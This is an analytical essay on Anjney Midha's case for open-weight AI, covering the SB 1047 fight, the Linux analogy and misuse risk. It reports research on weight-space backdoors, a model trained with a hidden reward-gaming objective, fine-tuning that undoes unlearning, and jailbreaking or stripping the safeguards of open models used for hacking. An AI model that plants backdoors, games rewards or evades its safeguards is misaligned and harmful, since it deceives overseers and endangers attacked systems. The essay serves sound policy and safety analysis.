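# Anjney Midha's case that open-weight AI models are safer and fairer

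## What has Anjney Midha argued about open-weight AI, and in what setting?

Anjney Midha is a technology investor who has argued publicly since 2023 that AI is safer and its benefits are shared more fairly when anyone can download the models. He first made the case as a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He now runs AMP, a company that offers AI start-ups money and computing power. He set out his views at length in June 2024, during a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models.

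### Open and closed models

A language model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' records. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the hospital sends the records to the developer's service and gets summaries back, without ever holding the weights. The developer can watch for misuse or close the account. With an open-weight model, such as Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, the hospital downloads about seven billion weights and runs the model on its own machines. It can also change the model's behaviour by training it a little further, called fine-tuning, at a small fraction of the original cost. Mistral cannot see what the hospital does with the model or take the weights back.

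A strictly open-source model would also give the hospital the code and enough information about the training data to rebuild the model. Most developers of open-weight models do not release their training data. Midha often says "open source" when he means open weights, as others do. California's SB 1047, as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), defines an open-source model as one that people may freely obtain, modify and redistribute, with no mention of data.

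### Midha's career and financial interests

Midha was a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, then co-founded and ran the computer-vision company Ubiquity6. The chat service Discord bought Ubiquity6 and made him vice president in charge of its products for outside developers. In that role, he launched a partnership with the image generator Midjourney. He joined a16z in 2023. The firm's profile, *Anjney Midha*, lists him as a venture partner with seats on the boards of seven AI companies, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both release open-weight models. It also lists Anthropic among his personal investments.

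AMP came next. Its mission is to "maximize the world's frontier output by scaling compute access", according to Murawczyk (2026) in *The Spinodal Moment*, a Stanford Review interview with Midha. *Anjney Midha’s Amp Committed About $1.3 Billion for AI Ventures* (2026), a short HedgeCo.Net digest of other outlets' coverage, puts the money committed to AMP at about $1.3 billion. It also mentions, without details, reports of AMP-linked money in Anthropic's funding rounds.

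These interests conflict. Mistral and Black Forest Labs stand to gain if the law leaves open releases alone, and to lose if it makes developers responsible for what others do with their models. Anthropic has released no open weights, and cheap open rivals threaten its sales. AMP should do well whenever more companies need computing power, whether or not they publish their weights. So we can't tell from his investments whether he is right, or even which side he should be on. But in 2024 he was speaking as a partner in a firm that was fighting the bill and had invested heavily in the companies he wanted to protect.

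### The campaign against SB 1047

On 11 December 2023, a16z published *Safety in Numbers* (Midha and Mensch, 2023), a podcast in which Midha interviewed Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, about keeping AI open. Mensch argued that a model is a neutral tool and that regulating it therefore makes no sense. a16z reissued the conversation on 24 May 2024, three days after the California Senate passed SB 1047, in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024). The page for the new edition opens with that passage, under Mensch's name. By 19 June, Midha was making the argument himself. His question-and-answer piece *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) compared AI models to databases and called them "neutral pieces of technology".

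SB 1047 was model-level regulation, meaning its duties fell on whoever built a model, not on whoever used one to do harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on 18 June, the day before Midha's piece appeared. The version before the committee covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The committee estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

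Before training such a model, a developer had to guard it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that listed the tests the developer would run. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit.

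Each developer would send a yearly certificate of compliance to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would charge fees to cover its costs. From 2027 the office could change the computing threshold but not the dollar threshold. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones.

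Midha overstated these duties in an important way. He said developers had to show that a model "can't possibly be used" for any of the dangers the bill listed, and asked how anyone could "prove a negative". The bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) points out. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, a polemic against a16z's campaign, attributes Midha's sentence to the firm and calls it simply untrue, which is right as far as the bill's wording goes.

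A better complaint concerned an exemption in the version of the bill in print that week. Developers would be exempt from most of the duties if they could give reasonable assurance, before training a model, that it would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee, which strongly favoured the bill, also found the exemption confusing and proposed deleting it.

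The warning that a developer could go to jail for perjury is in a16z's introduction to the piece, not in Midha's answers, though he did say that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin". The bill did require developers to submit the yearly certificate under penalty of perjury. An earlier version on the legislative database Legiplex required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign it, so the person at risk was a senior executive of a company that had spent more than $100 million on computing for one model. Brookings notes that perjury in California requires the signer to know that the statement is false. An executive whose honest forecast turned out wrong would not have committed perjury, whatever someone else later did with the model.

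Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made the same point on 1 July in an open letter to a16z and Y Combinator, a start-up investor that also opposed the bill. In the letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called Y Combinator's version of the jail claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. Wiener also objected to a16z's statement that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". The interviewer says those words in the June piece, and Midha takes them as given when answering.

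In the letter, Wiener answered several of Midha's other points. Midha had predicted that start-ups would move to friendlier states or countries. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, so moving to Texas would achieve nothing. He added that injured people could already sue developers of any size under ordinary negligence law, and that he was still waiting for the detailed amendments he had requested from both firms.

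Wiener was also inexact on one point. He wrote in the letter that the attorney general could sue only after a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. But the bill at that time also allowed civil penalties for violations that had harmed nobody, and it continued to do so until August.

a16z replied on 2 August in a letter of its own, a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), and the argument had improved. The firm granted that perjury generally takes purposeful conduct. Its objection now was that executives would have to swear to the size and likelihood of harms that nobody knows how to measure, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every risk imaginable. That is a reasonable worry about a badly fitting penalty. It is also a good deal less alarming than what founders had been hearing in June.

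The most contested provision for open-weight models was the shutdown requirement, which critics called a kill switch. A developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so a duty to do so would have ruled out open releases. The committee's amendments limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer", but left the words "a covered model" elsewhere in the same definition without that limit. Brookings accepts that this could have caused honest confusion. The final text removed the ambiguity.

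Wiener rewrote much of the bill in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. They limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning somebody else's model from all duties under the bill.

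Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for some of the changes, gave it measured support, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024). This put Midha on the opposite side from a company he had backed with his own money. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### What Midha wanted instead

Asked how he would regulate AI, Midha gave three principles, the first of which was to target misuse rather than models. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and laws aimed at malicious users. He objected to any fixed computing threshold because he expected cheaper training to soon push small companies over it.

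The second was to put AI security before AI safety. Midha used "safety" to mean the fear that models might go rogue or help to produce weapons of mass destruction, which he dismissed as largely science fiction. Security meant defence against people who use AI for familiar attacks such as targeted phishing, deepfakes and misinformation. He allowed that AI might make these attacks faster and more numerous, but said they were still the same attacks. He argued that the government should pay for AI tools to counter them.

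The third was to accelerate open source, including joint work between the United States and its allies, to avoid falling behind hostile countries.

Behind the principles are four arguments for openness:

- When anyone can examine a model, more people find its flaws and repair them.
- When anyone can run a model, a few companies cannot control the technology.
- Software, and AI research itself, grew out of work that people shared openly.
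- Small firms can build on a model they could never afford to train.

Midha makes the last two arguments in his own words in the June 2024 piece. He points out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI built on it. He also calls SB 1047 a "regressive tax" that large companies with large legal teams could bear and start-ups could not. All four arguments appear in the open letter that AMP signed two years later.

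### From the veto to the July 2026 letter

By August 2025 Washington had moved a long way towards a16z's position. Midha and a fellow partner, Martin Casado, discussed the change in *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), an episode of another of the firm's podcasts. a16z's summary describes a move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race", with a federal action plan that put open source near its centre. In it, a16z complains that people had wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk. The summary also mentions marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. This idea supports the case better than calling the dangers science fiction, because it makes the dispute about something people can measure.

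States still passed laws regulating AI models after SB 1047 was defeated. California passed a lighter law, SB 53, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Midha opposed. RAISE places requirements on advanced models and their developers, which his first principle rules out. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as closely matched to the California law, with the same "trust but verify" approach.

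In July 2026 the argument shifted from safety duties to an outright ban. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reported that investors were alarmed and that officials in Washington talked of a crackdown on Chinese AI. One idea under discussion was to forbid American companies to use Chinese open-weight models.

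On 24 July, a week after the release, a group of technology companies answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. It mentions neither China nor Moonshot. The signatories ask for wider access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. AMP signed, as did a16z, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

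Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run models, organised the letter, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed some days later, after their absence had become news. Anthropic never signed. Its chief executive wrote on 27 July, in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Masnick was unpersuaded and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban whatever makes such models useful.

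The letter is more cautious than Midha was in 2024. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Midha's company, AMP, was one of more than 270 organisations that signed, and its signature shows only that it found the text acceptable, not that Midha has changed his mind. The letter also asks for wider access to computing power, and providing that access is AMP's business.

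Midha has since spoken at length in public, in the Stanford Review interview of 8 October 2026. Murawczyk introduces it as a conversation about physics, venture capital, the stewardship of ecosystems and how to live well, and doesn't list open weights among the topics. Midha says in the interview that an investor who sees a great change coming can place some bets and wait, or can "shape the ecosystem". He fairly clearly prefers the second.

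## Do open weights make AI safer by letting more people find flaws, as with Linux?

Midha's main safety argument for open weights is an analogy with Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can read and correct its code, and many engineers think this makes it safer. The analogy holds fairly well for finding flaws in AI models, but much less well for fixing them.

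Suppose a university researcher downloads the weights of Mistral 7B, the model the hospital uses to summarise patients' records, and tests it on records of a kind Mistral never tried, such as ones written partly in Arabic. The researcher finds that the summaries sometimes leave out an allergy, and publishes the result. Mistral, or anyone else with the weights, fine-tunes a corrected version, and the hospital installs it. Patients are safer only if all of these steps happen.

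### Who has made the argument

Midha's clearest statement of this argument is in *Investing in Mistral*, a post he and two colleagues signed when a16z invested in the company. They wrote that no single engineering team can "catch every bug", whereas an open project lets a whole community improve a program's security, and that "AI is no different". The same post lists "less restrictive filtering" among the attractions of Mistral's models, so the community could add safeguards but started with fewer of them.

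In his June 2024 piece, Midha relied more on history, using the transformer to argue that there was "no chance we'd be here without open source". The example is sound, because OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer in 2018, a year after Google published the design. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) traces the pattern back to digit recognition work at Bell Labs in the 1960s and credits much of the field's progress to researchers who shared their datasets, code and benchmarks.

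But Google published a method, in a paper that people could read and understand. A company can publish its methods without releasing its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. The history also shows that sharing made AI advance faster, not that it made AI safer.

Several people who appeared with Midha on a16z's podcasts made arguments that resemble this one but mostly support something else. Webster and Midha (2024), in *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams*, discussed red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Ian Webster, who runs the testing company Promptfoo, said that only about five big labs had specialists doing this and that everyone else was "left in the dark". He wanted open-source testing tools. His argument doesn't depend on open weights, because a company can use such tools on a closed model through the developer's service.

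When Arthur Mensch told Midha that models are neutral tools, he was talking about what to regulate. He endorsed the safety argument elsewhere, by signing Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement calls openness "an antidote, not a poison", but admits that its signatories disagree about how to manage and release open-source AI.

Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, joined a panel that Midha led in February 2024. In the highlights a16z printed in *Making the Most of Open Source AI* (Zemlin, Baker and colleagues, 2024), Zemlin says that open-source communities are bad at explaining themselves to policymakers, and asks whether too few companies control the hardware and data. The Linux Foundation compared AI with Linux two years later, in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). It wrote that transparency has "repeatedly proven more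 secure than obscurity", but that "openness alone does not guarantee trust".

The July 2026 open letter on Microsoft's website, which AMP signed, is worded more cautiously. It says that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity" and that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models.

### How weights differ from source code

A programmer who suspects a fault in Linux can read the source code, find the line and explain to a colleague why it is wrong. Someone who opens Mistral 7B finds only numbers, with no explanation of what any of them does. Researchers can link some behaviours to patterns inside a model, but nobody can read one from start to finish and declare it sound. Recht compares open weights to an exe file, the finished form of a Windows program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. The comparison fairly describes how much an outsider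 can learn by looking, though it is slightly harsh because fine-tuning makes weights much easier to alter than an exe file.

A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and the code that turned that data into weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. So the researcher who caught the missing allergies could show that the fault exists, but could not check whether the training data contained too few Arabic records, or bad ones.

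*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several fully open model families, whose makers release weights, data and code. They include Pythia, SmolLM and OLMo (which Lambert helped build). The Linux comparison suits these models much better. But Recht knows of only two groups committed to this kind of openness, and calls them "vastly under-resourced".

Linux also has a process for accepting fixes. Anyone can submit a corrected line of code, and once a maintainer approves it, everyone gets it in the next version. Outsiders can't fix a Mistral model by sending the company a dozen corrected weights. They can fine-tune and publish their own copy, which helps the people who adopt it but may introduce new flaws. Only the developer decides what goes into the next official model.

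Midha seemed to accept some of this in June 2025, on the *Sovereign AI* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. As the host, Nathan Labenz, was remarking that open models aren't community-driven the way traditional open-source software is, Midha broke in with "No. They're nation state backed at this point." He then attributed the Chinese lab DeepSeek's open releases to the Chinese government's interest in soft power. That may well be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that "AI is no different".

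The weakest step is the last one, getting the repair to users. Linux users receive corrections as routine updates, but a corrected open model is a separate download. Old copies keep working, and the developer can't recall them. Software has the same problem to a lesser degree, because many people ignore updates. Prakash (2026) writes in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* that most successful cyberattacks exploit known flaws that somebody failed to patch. A closed developer can deliver repairs more reliably than either Linux or an open-model developer, because it can replace the model behind its service for every customer at once.

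However, replacing a model may cut researchers off from the version in which they found a fault. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that researchers need lasting access to the same model to repeat each other's tests. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights has that access permanently.

### The record of open-source software

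The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the argument in his 1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Since then it has become clear that even very widely used programs may have hardly anyone examining their code.

The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free library that much of the web relied on to encrypt its traffic. A missing check on the length of a message let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and although anyone could read it, nobody reported the problem for two years. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

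However, OpenSSL's open code did allow outsiders to find Heartbleed, once employers paid some of them to look. A Google engineer and a team at the Finnish security company Codenomicon discovered the bug independently, and OpenSSL published a fix on the day it announced the flaw.

In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way in, to two releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and had won the trust of its overstretched maintainer. The project's openness let the attacker join as a volunteer, but it also helped Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who didn't work on XZ, find the backdoor. Freund noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to the backdoor, and announced it publicly before the bad releases had reached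 most ordinary systems.

Jia Tan hid part of the code in compressed test files, which reviewers could not read as text and had no particular reason to open. This is worrying for AI because reviewers cannot read any of a model's weights as text either.

In 2026 AI began to find flaws that people had missed for decades. Prakash writes that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, found security problems in Linux, OpenBSD and Firefox. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security review. OpenUK's *Security and Vendor response* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that its tools had found 6,202 serious flaws across more than 1,000 open-source projects, but warns against comparing this figure with other companies' counts.

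These discoveries are evidence against Raymond's slogan as he meant it, since human reviewers had always been free to read the code. They support the case for open code, because outsiders could use an AI system to read it, but they support the case for open weights less, because the model that read the code was closed.

Prakash replies that open-weight models can do much of the same work. The security firm Aisle used smaller ones to reproduce many of the published Mythos findings. But reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, because the published report shows roughly where to look. Prakash's better evidence is work by Liu and colleagues, who used a coordinated group of copies of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome.

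Prakash also passes on an argument from Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. AI can now analyse finished programs without their source code, so keeping code secret protects a company less from attackers than it used to, while anyone with a capable model can help defend open code. Delangue has a business interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound, and it strengthens the case for open software. Whether people can find a model's flaws by examining its weights is a separate question.

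### What researchers have found with access to the weights

A tester who uses a closed model through its service usually sees only its inputs and outputs. A tester who has the weights can also watch the calculations in between, or change the model and see how its behaviour shifts. Three recent experiments suggest that this extra access helps testers a good deal.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret phrase appears in its input. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) studies 18 models and describes how someone could add a backdoor by altering a small share of the weights after training. A hospital that downloads a tampered copy could test it for weeks without ever typing the phrase.

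Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the secret phrase without running the model. The method uses the fine-tuned weights to score every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token belonged to the phrase. Both models tested were small, about a twentieth the size of Mistral 7B. An attacker who prepares for the method can also beat it. In eight models trained to evade detection, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights but no longer overall, so a defender would not have known which result to believe.

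In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a contest they ran that comes closer to a direct comparison. They trained a model with a hidden aim, which was to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward, including behavior the system rewarded by mistake. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all worked it out. The fourth team could only query the model through a service, and failed to find the aim.

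With only four teams, this evidence is suggestive at best. It also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data, which Mozilla found missing from all sixteen open releases.

Charnock and colleagues cite an experiment by Che and colleagues (2025) as further evidence. Che's team tested techniques that are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, using five kinds of attack that changed only the model's input and six that altered the model itself. They could undo even the best technique within 16 steps of fine-tuning, a trivial amount. The knowledge was still in the model, but someone testing it through a service could easily have concluded that it was gone. The finding is equally useful to developers who want better techniques and to anyone who wants to recover the knowledge.

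Much university research relies on this kind of access. Lambert's list of open-weight models that researchers have used runs from Meta's OPT in 2022 to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in 2026. Artzi takes the safety objections seriously in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, but he also calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. Even Amodei, who runs a closed developer, says researchers are among those who benefit from open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities.

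All three experiments used models that researchers had prepared for the purpose, so none caught a flaw in a product the public was using. They are good evidence that access to weights makes a skilled tester more effective, but weaker evidence that enough skilled testers will examine a model once a company publishes its weights. Heartbleed gives reason to doubt that they will.

### Giving testers access without public release

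Closed developers' reply is that they can show outside testers whatever they need without publishing anything. In Anthropic's contest, for example, the three successful teams worked on weights that the public never received. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that developers could give testers more generally. At the lowest, testers can only query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the highest, they can inspect its internal calculations, fine-tune it and study comprehensive information about how the developer built it. Confidentiality agreements and technical controls would limit the risk of leaks.

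In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors to examine AI companies much as financial auditors examine company accounts. The auditors would look at security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions. Published weights would reveal none of those things, so in this respect a good private audit would be better than a public release.

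In practice, testers get much less access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants more access, it can influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, but the two most thorough are not yet feasible.

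Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, worries about companies evaluating their own models. On The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), he summarized their results as "No model is ever high risk according to our internal eval."

Open weights have their strongest claim here. A researcher who downloads a model needs no invitation or confidentiality agreement and has no deadline, and the developer can't veto an awkward finding. Even a generous private scheme admits only people the developer or a regulator has chosen, and the person who spots a problem may be someone nobody would have thought to choose, as Freund was.

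The drawback of public testing is that it starts only after release, whereas private testers can examine a model while its developer can still hold it back. A developer could do both by testing privately first and then publishing the weights. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for mandatory safety testing of both open and closed models before release. That would allow open weights for any model that passed, but it would conflict with Midha's view that regulators should leave models alone.

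Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, defends a modest version of the many-eyes argument. Tang holds that open source makes shared safety work possible if people red-team together and disclose flaws responsibly, but that it doesn't make AI safer by itself. In software, responsible disclosure usually means telling the maintainers privately and keeping quiet until a fix is ready. That works because most users then install the fix. With open weights, a researcher who waits for the corrected model before publishing can still expose everyone running an old copy.

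## What happens when someone downloads a model to do harm?

Some people who download an open-weight model will use it to break into computers, defraud people or worse, and the developer can't stop them. This is the main objection to Midha's case. In 2024 he replied that AI only speeds up attacks criminals already make, and that governments should punish the criminals and equip their victims. He has turned out to be partly right about cyberattacks, but his replies about biological weapons are much weaker.

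### What a developer gives up

Suppose a criminal wants to break into the hospital that runs Mistral 7B and asks a closed model for help. The developer's filters may block the request. Its staff may notice a pattern, close the account and pass the details to the police. If the criminal runs an open-weight model at home, nobody is watching. The model may still refuse because its developer trained it to, but the criminal can remove that training. If the developer later publishes a safer version, the criminal can keep using the old one.

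The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this objection in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It lists benefits of open weights, including for its own research, but says that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Safeguards on open models are easy to bypass or remove. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests done for Anthropic on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether cost about $1,200, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). The altered model complied with every harmful request in a separate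 set of tests.

Most users don't need to do even that much. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face offered more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Some people download these models for legitimate work, since refusals also get in the way of novelists and security testers.

People can get past the safeguards on closed models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat safeguards on many kinds of request, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix the models behind their services.

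### Midha's replies

In his June 2024 piece, Midha supported his database comparison with one about cars. He said that making developers liable for modified models was like blaming a carmaker whenever a driver modifies a car and crashes it. He also replied that attackers would only do familiar things faster, and that defenders should have AI tools too.

The database comparison is the weakest of these replies. A database returns what somebody has put into it, whereas GLM-5.3 can find a software flaw that nobody has recorded and write code to exploit it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained it to get better at finding flaws by letting it practise. Midha could fairly answer that the same skill would help the hospital find its own flaws. But governments regulate many things with both good and bad uses, such as explosives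 and medicines, so calling a model neutral isn't much of an argument against regulating it.

Marginal risk is the better argument, but a16z doesn't attribute it to Midha or Casado in its summary of the August 2025 podcast by Casado and colleagues, so it is safest to treat it as the firm's.

### How to measure marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to name a specific threat, then work out how much harm it already causes and how well existing defences cope. Only then should researchers estimate what an open model adds, and how easily defenders could adapt. As a rough sum:

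*marginal risk = harm with the model − harm with existing tools − harm that new defences prevent*

Suppose fraudsters steal $10 million a year from hospitals using existing tools. With a new open model they would steal $16 million, but hospitals use the same model to stop $4 million of that. The marginal risk is $2 million a year. If hospitals stopped $7 million instead, the release would have left them $1 million better off. (These figures are invented.)

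Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found that most had left out part of the comparison. They concluded that the research could not yet show how large the marginal risk was. That criticism is equally fair to make of people who called open models dangerous and people who called them safe.

OpenAI later tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make an open-weight model. Before the company released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger one further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it was not a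 large advance on them.

This is a better test than asking the unaltered model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, because a serious attacker would alter the model. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its second comparison can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Each developer measures its model against those already available, including the last open release, so ten releases could each add a little risk and together add a great deal, without any one developer appearing reckless.

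### Cyberattacks

In the summer of 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

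| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Leading US closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The agencies also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best closed models managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code, on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 managed it on none, though its safeguards did not block the attempts.

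No one was defending the simulated network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. So the agencies conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems once someone has given it a way in. Many clinics and schools probably have systems like these.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests on the same kind of Chrome flaws, it produced a complete exploit (a working attack) in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April, did so in 56. In another test, a researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour's attention. Vonk writes that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

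Anthropic sells closed models, so it has something to gain from this finding, but others have found much the same. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a similar file-stealing page for Firefox.

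Midha was right that the methods are familiar, since criminals have exploited browser flaws for decades. But he was wrong to treat speed and scale as secondary. A criminal who must pay an expert for 20 hours will choose targets worth the fee. AISI estimates that a full-length run against the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. That model did not finish the attack, but if later ones can do so reliably at a similar price, a small clinic becomes worth attacking.

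Midha's case for arming defenders has held up better. Signatories of an open letter hosted by Microsoft say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the attack did not involve open weights. Hugging Face's Delangue says that systems that stop one such attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated.

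However, defenders gained most when they had the better model to themselves. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that even Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while chosen security partners tested it. Once a model is public, attackers have it too, and the hospital's safety depends on whether the hospital installs fixes before someone attacks.

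The lead that closed models have over open ones is also shrinking. AISI found that open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In July a Lawfare column concluded that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should improve cybersecurity instead. This is close to Midha's view, and it is probably correct over several years. But a delay of a few months can still be useful if people use it to fix software.

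Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, examines how much harm has followed so far. He had written in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he could see little public evidence that much had changed. Serious flaws in widely used software then surfaced in a rush that people called "Black October", and more hacks were reported. Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. The rush is hard to interpret because defenders also report more flaws when they search harder.

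### Biological weapons

The hospital can install a software update in an afternoon, but vaccinating a country takes much longer. Amodei makes this point in Anthropic's July 2026 statement, where he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He writes that defending against it would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model would help the attackers far more.

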